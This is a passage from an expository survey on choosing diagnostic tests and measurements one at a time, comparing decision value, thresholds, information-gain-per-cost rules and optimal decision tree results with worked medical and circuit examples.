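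Suppose A has already come back positive. The probability of disease is 0.50, so without another test the doctor would not treat, and the value is zero. If the doctor adds B, half of these patients will test positive on B as well. Their probability of disease rises to 0.95, and treating them is worth 0.95 × 4,000 − 0.05 × 6,000 = 3,500 each. B is therefore worth 0.50 × 3,500 − 400 = 1,350, and the doctor should order it.

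If A is negative, the probability is 0.059, and a positive B would raise it only to 0.543, still below the threshold. B cannot change the treatment, so the doctor should stop testing.

One step further back, 32 percent of patients get a positive A and 68 percent a negative one. Starting with A is therefore worth 0.32 × 1,350 + 0.68 × 0 − 20 = 412. The alternatives are much worse:

| Plan | Gain from treatment | Average cost of tests | Net value |
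|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 0 | 20 | −20 |
| B only | 520 | 400 | 120 |
| Both tests for everyone | 560 | 420 | 140 |
| B, then A if B is positive | 560 | 405 | 155 |
| A, then B if A is positive | 560 | 148 | 412 |

A one-step rule, which scores each test by its own decision value, uses only the second and third rows. It rejects A, the right first test, and selects the biopsy. If the biopsy is positive, A becomes worth doing and the rule adds it, for a net value of 155. The last three plans treat the same patients, those who test positive twice. The one-step rule loses 257 dollars per patient because of the cost of biopsies that a 20-dollar blood test would have made unnecessary.

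If the price of the biopsy rises to 600 dollars, A alone is still worth −20 and B alone is worth −80, so the one-step rule leads to no tests and no treatment, even though A followed by B is worth 348.

Gorry got a similar result when he assigned a much larger loss to missing chondrosarcoma, a cancer, than to missing the other tumour types. In seven simulated cases, the program chose no more than five tests each and diagnosed chondrosarcoma every time, including in one case where the probability of chondrosarcoma was about 0.01. With so large a loss, ruling out the disease would have taken several results together. The program stopped because it expected no single test to change the decision much. Gorry attributed this to its search, which looked only one test ahead.

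The user could set both the depth of the search and the number of tests it considered, so Gorry could have let the program look further ahead, but that required too much computation. He calculated that with one specific test for each of ten diseases, there would be about 30,000 ways to choose and order five of the tests, before counting the possible results. For the heart patients, 33 tests with two results each would mean updating 66 sets of probabilities to look one step ahead, and 4,224 more to look two steps ahead. Even a two-step search was impractical for this problem in 1967, and later hardness proofs show that faster machines do not remove the difficulty in general.

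Gorry also greatly reduced the computation by setting aside any test that currently cost more than it was worth and returning to it only when no other test looked useful. However, the program then used more tests on the heart patients. This could happen because a test can look worthless at the start and become valuable later, as test A does after a positive biopsy.

### When a risky test is worth doing at all

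Deciding whether one particular test is worth its risk is a simpler problem, and a doctor can solve it without a computer. Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer's 1980 paper *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* gave a method that added two thresholds to the treatment threshold. The doctor should neither test nor treat if the probability of disease is below the testing threshold, and should treat without testing if it is above the test-treatment threshold. The test is worth doing only between the two. Borst mentions suspected pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, as a case that needs this kind of reasoning, because both the definitive X-ray test and long-term blood thinners can cause complications.

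At the testing threshold, testing and then treating those who test positive is worth exactly as much as doing nothing:

p × Se × gain − (1 − p) × (1 − Sp) × harm − cost = 0

Here the cost includes any harm from the test itself, in the same unit as the gain and harm of treatment. Solving for p gives

testing threshold = ((1 − Sp) × harm + cost) / ((1 − Sp) × harm + Se × gain)

The upper threshold comes from setting the value of testing equal to the value of treating everyone:

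test-treatment threshold = (Sp × harm − cost) / (Sp × harm + (1 − Se) × gain)

The two thresholds are 0.171 and 0.898 for the biopsy, so a patient at 0.20 should have it if no other test is available. They are 0.277 and 0.854 for blood test A, so A alone is not worth doing at 0.20. Raising a test's risk brings its two thresholds closer together. If the combined cost and harm of the biopsy were more than 2,160, its thresholds would cross at the treatment threshold of 0.60, and no patient should have it, however uncertain the diagnosis.

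The formulas assume that no other test will follow. When a positive A can lead to a biopsy, the plan is worth 2,860 × p − 160, which is above zero when the prior probability p is more than 0.056. A patient with a probability of 0.10 falls below the testing thresholds of both tests, yet the plan that starts with A is worth 126. Doctors who apply the thresholds to each test separately will therefore leave some patients untested who should have had A first.

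### The General Diagnostic Engine

*Diagnosing Multiple Faults* (de Kleer and Williams, 1987) presents the General Diagnostic Engine (GDE), a program that chooses where to measure next when diagnosing a faulty circuit. It calculates the probability of each possible result from a diagram of the circuit, a rule for how each part behaves when it works, and the probability that each part fails. It therefore does not need a table like Warner's, with a probability for every finding in every disease.

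Their main example has three multipliers and two adders. With the inputs they chose, the multipliers' products, X, Y and Z, should each be 6. Adder 1 sums X and Y, and adder 2 sums Y and Z, so the outputs, F and G, should both be 12.

Suppose an engineer measures F and finds 10. The prediction of 12 relied on adder 1, multiplier 1 and multiplier 2, so at least one of them is faulty. De Kleer and Williams call such a set a conflict. The engineer then measures G and finds 12, as expected, which leads to a second conflict. If adder 1 and multiplier 1 work, Y must be 10 − 6 = 4. If multiplier 3 and adder 2 also work, G should be 4 + 6 = 10, but it is 12. So at least one of those four parts is faulty.

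A candidate is a set of faulty parts that accounts for everything observed, so it must include at least one part from every conflict. Five parts can be faulty in 32 combinations, but GDE stores only the smallest candidates, since adding another faulty part to a candidate always gives another candidate. After the two measurements, it stores four: adder 1 alone, multiplier 1 alone, adder 2 with multiplier 2, and multiplier 2 with multiplier 3.

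The probabilities come from the failure rates. If each part fails independently with probability 0.01, the chance that all five work is 0.99 to the fifth power, or 0.951, and a single fault is about 100 times as likely as a given pair of faults. After each measurement, GDE uses Bayes' rule to remove the candidates that predicted a different value and rescale the probabilities of the rest. When a candidate predicts no value at a given point, De Kleer and Williams assume that a faulty part is equally likely to produce any of the possible values, 16 in this example.

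GDE then picks the measurement that leaves the lowest expected entropy, which is the one with the highest EIG. It uses entropy because the entropy of the candidates estimates how many measurements remain: finding one item among 1/p equally likely ones by repeated halving takes a number of steps proportional to log(1/p). De Kleer and Williams considered searching the full decision tree but rejected it because it required too much computation.

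The score is also easy to compute. A circuit measurement has no random error, so when every candidate predicts a value, the EIG is the entropy of the result, and the best measurement is the one whose result is hardest to predict. GDE reports a "cost" for each measurement, equal to one minus the EIG in natural logarithms. This is 1 for a measurement that gives no information and about 1 − 0.69 = 0.31 for one that separates two equally likely candidates.

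De Kleer and Williams gave the circuit two faults that partly hide each other. Multiplier 2 gives a result that is 2 too low, and adder 2 gives one that is 2 too high, so G looks correct. The run went as follows:

| Latest measurement | Most probable candidates | Best next measurement |
|---|---|---|
| None | No fault, 0.951 | F or G, cost 0.88 |
| F = 10 | Adder 1, multiplier 1 or multiplier 2, 0.323 each | G, cost 0.28 |
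| G = 12 | Adder 1 or multiplier 1, 0.478 each | X, cost 0.28 |
| X = 6 | Adder 1, 0.942 | Y, cost 0.90 |
| Y = 4 | Multiplier 2 with at least one other part | Z |
| Z = 6 | Adder 2 with multiplier 2, 0.970 | None left |

At the start, F and G are the best choices because each depends on three parts, any of which could have failed, while each of the products depends on only one. After the first measurement, Z is a poor choice, scoring 0.95 (lower is better), because it would be 6 under all the leading candidates.

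After the third measurement, GDE gave a probability of 0.942 to a fault in adder 1, which was working. De Kleer and Williams suggest that diagnosis can stop when one candidate approaches a threshold such as 0.9, and that the threshold should be higher when a mistake would have worse consequences. An engineer who stopped at 0.9 would have replaced the wrong part. The probability was reasonable, because pairs of faults that cancel each other are rare. The rule saved no measurements here, since the engineer had to measure all five points to find the actual pair of faults.

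A simpler example, with four inverters in a row, shows the rule's usual behaviour. Each inverter turns a 1 into a 0 or a 0 into a 1. When only the input is known, the best place to measure is the far end, where a fault in any of the four would show. If the output there is wrong, the best next point is the middle, as in the familiar method of halving the search. The middle scores 0.31, against about 0.45 for the points on either side, and lower is better. If the first inverter fails with probability 0.025 instead of 0.01, the best point moves to just after it, because measuring there now comes closest to splitting the probability of a fault evenly.

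### How much one step of lookahead loses in a circuit

De Kleer, Olivier Raiman and Mark Shirley later examined the one-step rule in a paper whose title gives its conclusion, *One Step Lookahead Is Pretty Good*. The adder-multiplier circuit is a small example of this. After F = 10 there are three nearly equally likely suspects, and each useful measurement separates one of them from the other two. If only one part is faulty, the engineer needs one more measurement a third of the time and two more the rest of the time, an average of 1.67. No other order does better, because a measurement with two possible results cannot separate three suspects at once.

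The entropy rule suits the circuit problem for two reasons. It rewards partial progress, whereas decision value gives no credit to a test that changes the treatment only in combination with another. De Kleer and Williams also assume that every measurement costs the same. Without that assumption, the entropy rule can do as badly as Gorry's, since it too would order the 400-dollar biopsy before the blood test.

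### Valuing a group of tests together

In *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information* (1993), David Heckerman, Eric Horvitz and Blackford Middleton proposed a way to look past the next test without searching the decision tree. The method assumes that the patient either has a disease or does not, that the doctor chooses between two actions, and that test errors are independent among the ill and among the healthy. Each result then has a weight of evidence, and the weights of several results add up. The doctor should treat if the total is large enough to raise the probability of disease above the treatment threshold.

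Ten tests with two possible results each have 1,024 combinations of results. Heckerman and his co-authors approximate these with a normal distribution. The central limit theorem implies that the sum of many independent quantities is approximately normal, and its mean and variance are the sums of the separate means and variances. This lets them estimate the chance that the total passes the threshold, once for ill patients and once for healthy ones.

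Suppose a doctor has ten different blood tests, each with the accuracy and price of test A. A positive result adds 2 bits of evidence and a negative one subtracts 2. At a prior of 0.20 and a treatment threshold of 0.60, the total must exceed 2.58 bits to justify treatment. No single test can reach that, so a one-step rule would order none of them. Among ill patients the total has a mean of 12 bits and a standard deviation of 5.06, and a bell curve gives a probability of 0.969 that it passes the threshold. Among healthy patients the mean is −12 and the probability is 0.002. Multiplying these probabilities by the gains and harms and subtracting 200 dollars for the tests gives a net value of about 565 dollars, compared with an exact value of 543. The bell curve is least accurate in its tails, and the exact probability of treating a healthy patient is 0.006. With only five tests the error is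 larger. The bell curve gives 525 dollars and the exact value is 458.

A program can use this calculation to decide whether to continue testing. It ranks the tests by their separate values, then calculates the value of the best two as a group, the best three, and so on. If any group is worth more than it costs, the program should continue. This corrects a flaw in the one-step rule, which stops too early when no single test is enough on its own.

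The price of a group covers every test in it, so it leaves out the savings from stopping early. For blood test A and the biopsy, the exact value of the group is 560 − 420 = 140. That is enough to justify testing, but far below the 412 the doctor gets by doing A first and ordering the biopsy only when A is positive.

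## Dividing information by cost, 1989 to today

De Kleer and Williams assumed that every measurement costs the same, so their circuit program could ignore cost. Medical tests vary widely in cost, from a question at the bedside to an operation. In 1989, S. W. Norton introduced IDX, a program that learned decision trees and scored each test by dividing its EIG by its cost.

A decision tree starts with one test and gives the next test, or a diagnosis, for each result. A program can learn one from the records of past patients with known diagnoses. It estimates the EIG of every test from the records, places the best-scoring test at the top, splits the records by result and repeats the process on each group. The finished tree is a policy, but the program builds it greedily, one test at a time.

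### Three formulas

Two other formulas date from about the same time. Tan and Schlimmer, who worked on robots that sense and grasp objects, squared the gain in a program called CS-ID3. Núñez, who studied medical diagnosis, used the gain as an exponent in a program called EG2. Turney (1995), in *Cost-Sensitive Classification*, wrote all three scores in a comparable form:

IDX score = EIG / cost

CS-ID3 score = EIG² / cost

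EG2 score = (2^EIG − 1) / (cost + 1)^ω

The exponent ω is a number from 0 to 1 that the user chooses.

Under IDX's ratio, a test with half the gain of another scores the same if it costs half as much. Under CS-ID3, the less informative test has to cost a quarter as much, so CS-ID3 gives more weight to information gain than IDX does.

The numerator of EG2 is 2^EIG − 1. Two to the power of an entropy is the number of equally likely diagnoses that would be just as uncertain, and 2^EIG is the factor by which the test is expected to shrink that number, averaged on a logarithmic scale. The numerator is about 0.69 times the gain when the gain is small, 1 when the gain is one bit and 7 when it is three bits. EG2 therefore favours informative tests strongly when there are many possible diagnoses, but only slightly when the question is whether one disease is present, because the gain then cannot exceed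 one bit. The 1 added to the cost prevents a free test from getting an infinite score. The exponent ω sets how much the cost counts, from not at all at 0 to fully at 1. Turney noted that Núñez suggested no principled way to choose ω. Some recent systems built on language models use the logarithm of the cost, which also reduces the effect of high prices.

Suppose that the doctor can also use questionnaire C, which costs one dollar and has a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.60. At the prior of 0.20, a positive answer raises the probability of disease to 0.273 and a negative one lowers it to 0.143. Its EIG is 0.0186 bits, about a tenth of blood test A's. The table gives each score multiplied by 1,000, with ω at 1:

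| Formula | Questionnaire C, 1 dollar | Blood test A, 20 dollars | Biopsy B, 400 dollars | Price at which the biopsy would match A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDX | 18.6 | 9.1 | 1.2 | 54 dollars |
| CS-ID3 | 0.35 | 1.66 | 0.60 | 145 dollars |
| EG2 | 6.50 | 6.42 | 1.01 | 62 dollars |

IDX ranks the questionnaire first by a factor of two, and CS-ID3 ranks it last. EG2 gives C and A almost equal scores, and their order depends on the unit of money. If the doctor counts costs in tens of dollars, A ranks first by a wide margin, because the 1 that EG2 adds to each cost then represents ten dollars. The other two formulas give the same ranking whatever the unit. EG2 ranks the biopsy above A if ω is less than about 0.37.

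### Results on medical records

Turney compared the formulas on five sets of medical records, covering liver disorders, heart disease, hepatitis, diabetes and thyroid disease, with between 155 and 3,772 patients each. He took the test prices from the 1992 fee schedule of the Ontario Ministry of Health. He put all three formulas into the same tree-learning program, C4.5, which otherwise ignores cost, so his results compare the formulas rather than the original programs. For example, he left out the ability of Norton's IDX to look several tests ahead.

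Turney split each set of records at random ten times, using two thirds to learn a tree and one third to test it. Each patient's cost was the price of the tests on their path through the tree, plus a penalty if the diagnosis was wrong. He tried seven penalties from $10 to $10,000. To compare results across diseases, he divided the average cost by a standard cost, which is the total price of all the tests plus the expected penalty for always guessing the most common diagnosis.

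In Turney's accounting, the first blood test on a patient included a collection fee of 2.10 dollars and later ones did not, so a liver test cost 7.27 dollars if it was the first and 5.17 dollars after that. The difference was much larger for some heart measurements during exercise, where the first of a group cost 102.90 dollars and the next cost 1 dollar.

Turney also labelled each test as immediate or delayed. If a blood test goes to a laboratory overnight, the doctor cannot use its result to decide which other tests to request on the same sample. When a patient reached a delayed test, Turney therefore charged for every test that could follow it in the tree, including those on branches the patient would never reach. In his example, a 7-dollar delayed test could lead to either of two others, at 10 and 8 dollars, so a patient who reached it was charged 25 dollars for all three.

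The results, as percentages of the standard cost (lower is better):

| Program | All seven penalties | Penalties of 10 to 100 dollars | Same, if all results are immediate | Same, if tests share no fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4.5, ignoring cost | 77 | 82 | 59 | 80 |
| CS-ID3 | 61 | 49 | 39 | 48 |
| IDX | 58 | 43 | 36 | 42 |
| EG2 | 58 | 43 | 36 | 42 |
| ICET | 49 | 29 | 28 | 25 |

Dividing by cost in some form nearly halved the total cost when errors cost about as much as tests. IDX and EG2 performed the same, which fits the arithmetic above, since their numerators hardly differ for small gains. CS-ID3 did slightly worse, so its extra weight on informative tests did not help here. When errors cost thousands of dollars, test prices matter little and the programs' results are more similar.

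ICET, which Turney introduced in this work, had the lowest costs. It ran EG2 repeatedly with false prices chosen by a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on evolution. The algorithm began with 50 random sets of prices, built a tree from each, measured the tree's actual total cost on held-back records, and recombined the best sets over 20 generations. ICET took 23 minutes on average, compared with two seconds for the other programs.

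False prices could improve the trees because EG2 looks only one test ahead. It may choose a cheap test to avoid an expensive one, then need the expensive one anyway and pay for both. Turney called this the horizon effect, a term from computer chess, where programs put off a loss until it is just beyond the last move they consider. If the false prices make the cheap test look costly, EG2 goes straight to the expensive one.

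ICET also took the penalty for errors into account, whereas the other four programs produced the same tree whether an error cost 10 dollars or 10,000. As the penalty rose, ICET spent more on tests and its error rate fell. The penalty used in training did not have to be exact. When Turney trained ICET with a penalty of 100 dollars and evaluated it with a penalty of 50, its cost was 33 percent of standard, compared with 43 to 49 percent for the three formulas. When he evaluated it with a penalty of 500 dollars, it had almost no advantage over them. Its advantage also disappeared when missing a disease cost eight times as much as a false alarm, which is closer to medical practice than equal penalties. Turney suggests that this is because ill patients were usually the smaller group in the records, which makes illness harder to learn.

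Bayer-Zubek and Dietterich (2005), in *Integrating Learning from Examples into the Search for Diagnostic Policies*, compared greedy rules with a search through whole policies. Their example policy for diagnosing diabetes measures body mass index for $1 and orders a $22.78 insulin test only if the index is large. Its expected total, including the cost of wrong diagnoses, is $28.99. Doing the insulin test first leads to the same diagnoses but raises the expected total to $40.14.

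They used five sets of records, three with Turney's prices and two in which every test cost 1. For each set they chose five levels of penalty and made 20 random splits into training and test patients. The greedy methods were Norton's ratio, Norton's ratio with the cost of errors used to choose the final diagnosis and prune the tree, and one-step decision value, which is Gorry's rule. The other four methods were versions of a search algorithm called AO*, which keeps an optimistic estimate of the cost of each unfinished policy and ignores any policy whose estimate is already higher than the cost of a completed one.

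Bayer-Zubek and Dietterich used a statistical test to compare every pair of methods on each split, giving one point for a win and half a point for a tie. A method that did no better or worse than its rivals would score 300 out of 600 on each disease.

Norton's plain ratio scored below 300 on all five sets. Adding the cost of errors improved its score on every set and put it first on the breast cancer records. But every test in that set cost the same, so dividing by cost changed nothing, and the result supports EIG but not the ratio. One-step decision value came first on two sets and last on two others. The only method to score above 300 on all five sets was a version of AO* that stopped expanding a branch when the possible improvement was too small for the data to confirm.

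That restriction mattered because a full search can fit the training records too closely. In one run, the policies kept improving on the training patients, but after about 350 steps they got worse on new ones. The full searches also took several orders of magnitude more computing time than the greedy rules, although none needed more than 1,000 seconds. The comparison left out shared fees and delays, because Bayer-Zubek and Dietterich assumed that the doctor does tests one at a time, sees each result at once and pays the same price in any order.

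### Dividing or subtracting

Norton's plain ratio did poorly partly because it gives no rule for when to stop testing. Every test that is expected to give some information and has a finite price gets a positive score, so a doctor who follows the ratio alone will eventually order all of them, however harmless the disease. The programs stopped for other reasons, such as running out of tests or reaching a group of past patients who all had the same diagnosis.

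Raiffa and Schlaifer subtracted cost from decision value, and a doctor can do the same with EIG by choosing an exchange rate k, in bits per dollar:

score = EIG − k × cost

The doctor orders the test with the highest score and stops when no score is above zero. If k is 0.005, for example, a bit is worth 200 dollars, A scores 0.082 and C scores 0.014, and the biopsy is far below zero. The choice among the three tests depends on the rate:

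| Value of one bit | Test that subtraction selects |
|---|---|
| Less than 54 dollars | None |
| 54 to 116 dollars | Questionnaire C |
| 116 to 1,229 dollars | Blood test A |
| More than 1,229 dollars | Biopsy B |

The ratio selects C at every rate because it ranks the tests without using one, but a stopping rule does require a rate. The natural rule is to stop when no test provides more than k bits per dollar. Since EIG / cost > k exactly when EIG − k × cost > 0, the two methods agree, for the same k, on whether any test is worth doing and can disagree only on which one to do first.

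Which of them is right depends on what else the money could buy. If the doctor had 20 different questionnaires like C, with independent errors, together they would cost 20 dollars and provide 0.29 bits. Blood test A costs the same and provides 0.18 bits, so the ratio would correctly rank the questionnaires first. With only one questionnaire, the doctor cannot buy more information at the same rate, and its high ratio is little help in deciding how to spend the other 19 dollars.

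Choosing tests by EIG alone puts the biopsy (B) before the blood test (A), and accounting for cost can also prevent this mistake. When only these two tests are available and a bit is worth between 560 and 1,229 dollars, subtracting cost produces the best plan from the previous section, which starts with A and adds B only after a positive result. Dividing by cost, with a stopping rule, produces the same plan when a bit is worth between 560 and about 2,080 dollars.

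However, the right amount to pay for a bit depends on the treatment. If the gain and harm of treatment were both ten times smaller, no test in this example would be worth its price, although each would still provide as many bits as before. Anyone who sets a price per bit therefore has to account for the stakes that Good and Card hoped to avoid estimating. Bayer-Zubek and Dietterich make a similar objection to the early cost-sensitive programs, whose goal they call ill-defined because it doesn't include how much money an avoided error is worth.

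A third approach puts information strictly before cost. Rodler, Schmid and Schekotihin (2017), in *Inexpensive Cost-Optimized Measurement Proposal for Sequential Model-Based Diagnosis*, describe a program for diagnosing faults in devices and software. It first finds the most informative set of measurements, then chooses the cheapest of all the sets that are equally informative. The user can set a tolerance so that slightly less informative sets also count as equal. This approach needs no exchange rate between information and cost, and it works well when many measurements are equally informative. With tests as different as A, B and C, it would choose the biopsy unless the tolerance were more than 0.309 bits, the difference in information between the biopsy and A.

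### When a ratio gives the best order

In *Troubleshooting under Uncertainty* (1994), Heckerman, Breese and Rommelse studied the repair of broken devices and applied their methods to printing problems, photocopiers, cars and gas turbines. They published the approach in a journal article in 1995. Suppose that exactly one part is faulty, part i is at fault with probability p(i), and replacing it costs C(i). The technician replaces one part at a time and checks whether the device works. Replacing parts in descending order of p(i) / C(i) gives the lowest average cost.

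The proof for two parts compares the expected costs of the two orders. Replacing part 1 first costs C(1), plus C(2) if part 1 was not the cause, for an expected cost of C(1) + (1 − p(1)) × C(2). Starting with part 2 has an expected cost of C(2) + (1 − p(2)) × C(1). The first total is smaller when p(1) × C(2) > p(2) × C(1), or equivalently when p(1) / C(1) > p(2) / C(2). With more parts, swapping two neighbours in the list leaves the expected cost of all the others unchanged, so the same comparison applies to each neighbouring pair. Heckerman and colleagues credit Kalagnanam and Henrion with the general result.

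The ratio works here because the technician must continue until the device works, and each failed repair raises the probabilities of all the remaining parts by the same factor, so their order does not change.

Ranking repairs by expected information gain (EIG) per dollar instead of probability of success per dollar can give the wrong order. Suppose a printer has a 0.70 chance of a faulty driver, which costs 50 dollars to replace, and a 0.30 chance of a faulty cable, which costs 25. Dividing probability by cost gives 0.014 for the driver and 0.012 for the cable, so the driver comes first, for an average cost of 57.50 dollars. But trying either repair shows which part was faulty, so both have the same EIG of 0.881 bits. Dividing EIG by cost therefore puts the cheaper cable first, which raises the average cost to 60 dollars. EIG does not include the benefit of fixing the printer on the first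 try.

The result assumes that only one part is faulty, that the price of a repair does not depend on earlier repairs, and that the technician learns nothing between repairs except whether the device works. A doctor who tries one treatment after another for a persistent symptom is in a similar position if the symptom has a single cause and recovery is visible. In practice, a patient may have two conditions, and a treatment can help even when the doctor has suspected the wrong cause.

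*Decision-Theoretic Troubleshooting* (Breese and Heckerman, 1996) extends the rule to parts that a technician can inspect before repairing them. Of the two prices, only the inspection price then affects the best order. The technician has to repair the faulty part whatever the order, so the expected repair bill stays the same. The 1994 report had included the repair price in the ratio.

For other observations, such as checking the headlights when a car won't start, the program compares the expected cost of going straight to repairs with the expected cost of making the observation first and then choosing the best order of repairs for each result. It makes the observation only if the second cost is lower. Heckerman and colleagues chose this one-step method because the decision tree needed for an exact solution was too large. With five parts and three possible observations, the full tree has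 nearly 340,000 endpoints.

They also added a stopping rule. The technician can always call a service centre, which is certain to fix the device at a price Cs, and should do so when 1 / Cs is larger than the ratio of every remaining repair. This rule is approximate. If the service call for the printer costs 60 dollars, its ratio is 0.0167 and the technician following the rule calls the service centre at once, but replacing the driver and then, if necessary, the cable would have cost 57.50 dollars on average.

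### Invasiveness and delay as costs

The cost in these formulas can include things other than money, such as delay. Suppose that questionnaire C takes a day to score, blood test A and the biopsy give results the same day, and a day's delay counts as 30 dollars. C's cost rises to 31 dollars, and its gain per cost falls from 0.0186 to 0.0006 bits per dollar. C drops from first place to last, behind A at 0.0091 and the biopsy at 0.0012.

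A fixed charge affects cheap tests most. C falls behind A once a day's delay costs more than 1.04 dollars, and behind the biopsy once it costs more than about 14 dollars. A doctor who cannot say exactly what a day's delay costs may still be sure that it is more than 14 dollars, which is enough to rank C last.

Turney considered including delay in the price of a test but decided against it. He asked how much it costs to bring a patient in for two blood samples instead of one, and whether that cost should include the disruption to the patient's life. Instead of pricing the delay, he charged for every test that might follow a delayed one, but he acknowledged that this rule does not easily handle delays that range from seconds to years.

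A doctor can put a dollar cost on invasiveness in the same way, by multiplying the probability of each harm by its dollar value. Suppose the biopsy has a one in 10,000 risk of death. If a life is valued at one million dollars, the risk adds 100 dollars to the cost, and the biopsy's gain per dollar is 0.00098. At ten million dollars a life, the risk adds 1,000 dollars and the gain per dollar falls to 0.00035. The slow questionnaire scores 0.00060, so which test ranks higher depends on the value placed on a life.

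The harm can also depend on the patient. Turney mentions an exercise test that might trigger a heart attack in someone who has heart disease. Suppose such a test costs 100 dollars and causes a complication in 1 percent of people with the disease, with the harm valued at 20,000 dollars. At a probability of disease of 0.20, the expected cost is 140 dollars, and at 0.50 it is 200. The doctor therefore has to recalculate both the cost and the EIG after every result.

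Another of Turney's examples is a useful question that neither rule would select. The dye used in some X-ray examinations can cause an allergic reaction, so a doctor should first ask about allergies. If the answer reveals nothing about the diagnosis, the question's EIG is zero, and so is its gain per cost. Suppose 2 percent of patients have a reaction that does 10,000 dollars of harm. A one-dollar question that identifies those patients saves about 200 dollars per patient on average. The doctor sees this saving only by comparing plans that include both the question and the examination.

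All these calculations put money, pain, risk and time on one scale. Bayer-Zubek and Dietterich state this as an assumption and refer to research on eliciting patients' preferences for this purpose. *Which test to perform?* models a patient with realistic symptoms, compares tests by accuracy, price and physical risk, alone and in combination, and concludes that information alone is not an adequate basis for the choice. A single scale hides who bears each burden, since the patient bears the pain while an insurer may pay the bill. Turney remarks that doctors in most industrialised countries are not affected by the price of the tests they order, and that fear of lawsuits encourages unnecessary ones. When there is no agreed price for a harm, a doctor can set a limit on it instead, for example by excluding any test above a certain risk of death, and use the ratio only for the remaining tests.

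### Tests ordered together

Delay also gives doctors a reason to order several tests at once. The prices add up, apart from any shared fees, but the patient waits only as long as the slowest test takes, which can change which tests are worth doing. Suppose that A and C each take a day and that a day still costs 30 dollars. On its own, A costs 50 dollars including the wait and provides 0.0036 bits per dollar, while C provides only 0.0006. Ordered together, they cost 51 dollars and provide 0.196 bits, or 0.0038 bits per dollar. The pair ranks above A alone because C adds a little information for one more dollar and no extra waiting, but a rule that scores tests one at a time would not find this.

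A doctor who orders tests together pays for the second even when the first result would have made it unnecessary. Ordering A and the biopsy together costs 272 dollars more per patient than ordering the biopsy only after a positive A, and leads to the same treatments. If each test takes a day, doing A first makes 32 percent of patients wait an extra day. Ordering both at once is therefore cheaper only if a day's delay costs more than 850 dollars, as it might in an emergency.

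Turney's liver records are an extreme case because all five tests were blood tests with delayed results. His rule assumes that the doctor must request every test that might be needed without waiting for the first result, even if the patient could easily return the next day. The order of the tests therefore made no difference to their cost, and the problem was to choose the best subset.

### A fixed budget

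Suppose the doctor has 400 dollars to spend, and only blood test A and the biopsy are available. Using the ratio, the doctor chooses A, which leaves 380 dollars, too little for the biopsy. The doctor gets 0.18 bits, when the biopsy alone would have provided 0.49.

The failure has the same cause as the choice of C over A. Dividing by cost assumes that unspent money can buy more information at the same rate, but here there is nothing else to buy. Adding questionnaire C helps little, because the rule selects C and then A, for a total of 0.196 bits, which leaves too little money for the biopsy. If C and the biopsy were the only tests, the rule would select C and gain 0.0186 bits, about a twenty-sixth of what the biopsy provides. This factor has no upper limit, because an even cheaper and less informative question could still have the highest ratio.

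In the example with A and B, choosing by the ratio fails only for budgets from 400 dollars to just under 420. A smaller budget cannot cover the biopsy anyway, and 420 dollars covers both tests. The range widens with each cheap test that ranks ahead of the biopsy by the ratio. If the cheap tests together cost 200 dollars, a doctor with any budget from 400 to just under 600 dollars would spend too much on them to afford the biopsy.

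Checking that each test is affordable does not prevent this. *Designing Informative Actions* (Arxidin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses such a check to score experiments that language models propose for finding out which component of an AI system is responsible for an improvement. An experiment that exceeds the budget scores zero, and any other scores its EIG divided by its cost. On a separate set of 60 research scenarios with four possible experiments each, gain per cost agreed fairly well with the judgements of 18 people with graduate research experience (average correlation 0.733). But each score covers a single experiment, so dividing by cost rewards saving part of the budget even when there is nothing else to spend it on. With 400 dollars, A and the biopsy would both pass the check, and A would still come first. The usual fix is to compare all the tests chosen by the ratio, taken together,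 with the best single test the doctor can afford, and choose the better option. Here that selects the biopsy, and under certain conditions the method has a proved guarantee.

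## Proofs of when choosing one test at a time works and when it fails, since 1976

Gorry could not search the whole tree of tests in 1967, and in 1976 Laurent Hyafil and Ronald Rivest proved that what is now called the optimal decision tree problem is NP-hard. This means that a method that solved every case quickly would also solve a large family of famous problems, which nobody knows how to solve quickly. The optimal decision tree problem has n possible diagnoses with known probabilities. Each test has a cost and a fixed result for each diagnosis, so the tests make no errors. A policy must continue until one diagnosis remains, and the best policy does this at the lowest expected cost.

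It is also NP-hard to find a policy that is certain to cost less than about ln n times the optimum, where n is the number of diagnoses and ln is the natural logarithm, according to Zhuo and Nagarajan (2025) in *A Simple Approximation Algorithm for Optimal Decision Tree*. For 100 diagnoses, ln n is 4.6. Szyfelbein (2026), in *Simpler Logarithmic Approximation Algorithms for the Optimal Decision Tree and Adaptive Set Cover*, notes one exception, for average cost when all diagnoses are equally likely, all tests cost the same and the number of possible results is fixed. These theorems concern the hardest cases. On records with few tests, Bayer-Zubek and Dietterich's searches through whole policies all finished within 1,000 seconds.

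### Ruling out as much probability as possible

Generalised binary search is a greedy rule for tests without errors. It picks the test that is expected to rule out the most probability per dollar. If the diagnoses that would give a positive result hold a share q of the remaining probability, a positive result rules out 1 − q and a negative one rules out q. The expected amount is

q × (1 − q) + (1 − q) × q = 2q(1 − q)

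The EIG of the same test is the entropy of its result, as in de Kleer and Williams's circuits. Both quantities are highest at q = 0.50 and fall steadily on either side, so they rank all two-result tests of equal cost in the same order.

*Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (Golovin, Krause and Ray, 2010) calls the two rules equivalent without these conditions, which is too strong. Suppose a 20-dollar test splits the probability 50-50 and an 8-dollar test splits it 10-90. The 8-dollar test gives more bits per dollar (0.059 against 0.050), but the 20-dollar test rules out more probability per dollar on average (0.025 against 0.0225). The rules can also disagree at equal prices if a test has three results. A 70-15-15 split has a higher EIG than a 50-50 split (1.18 bits against 1), but it rules out less of the probability on average (0.465 against 0.50).

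Researchers have proved several upper limits on the ratio of a greedy rule's expected cost to the lowest possible expected cost. Zhuo and Nagarajan list most of them. In the table, p_min is the probability of the least likely diagnosis.

| Probabilities of the diagnoses | Tests | Greedy rule | Limit | Limit for 100 equally likely diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Two results, any prices | Probability ruled out per dollar | ln n | 4.6 |
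| Equal | Any number of results, any prices | Probability ruled out per dollar | 4(1 + ln n) | 22 |
| Any | Two results, equal prices | Probability ruled out, or EIG | 4 ln(1/p_min) | 18 |
| Any | Any number of results, any prices | Number of diagnoses ruled out per dollar | 8(1 + ln n) | 45 |

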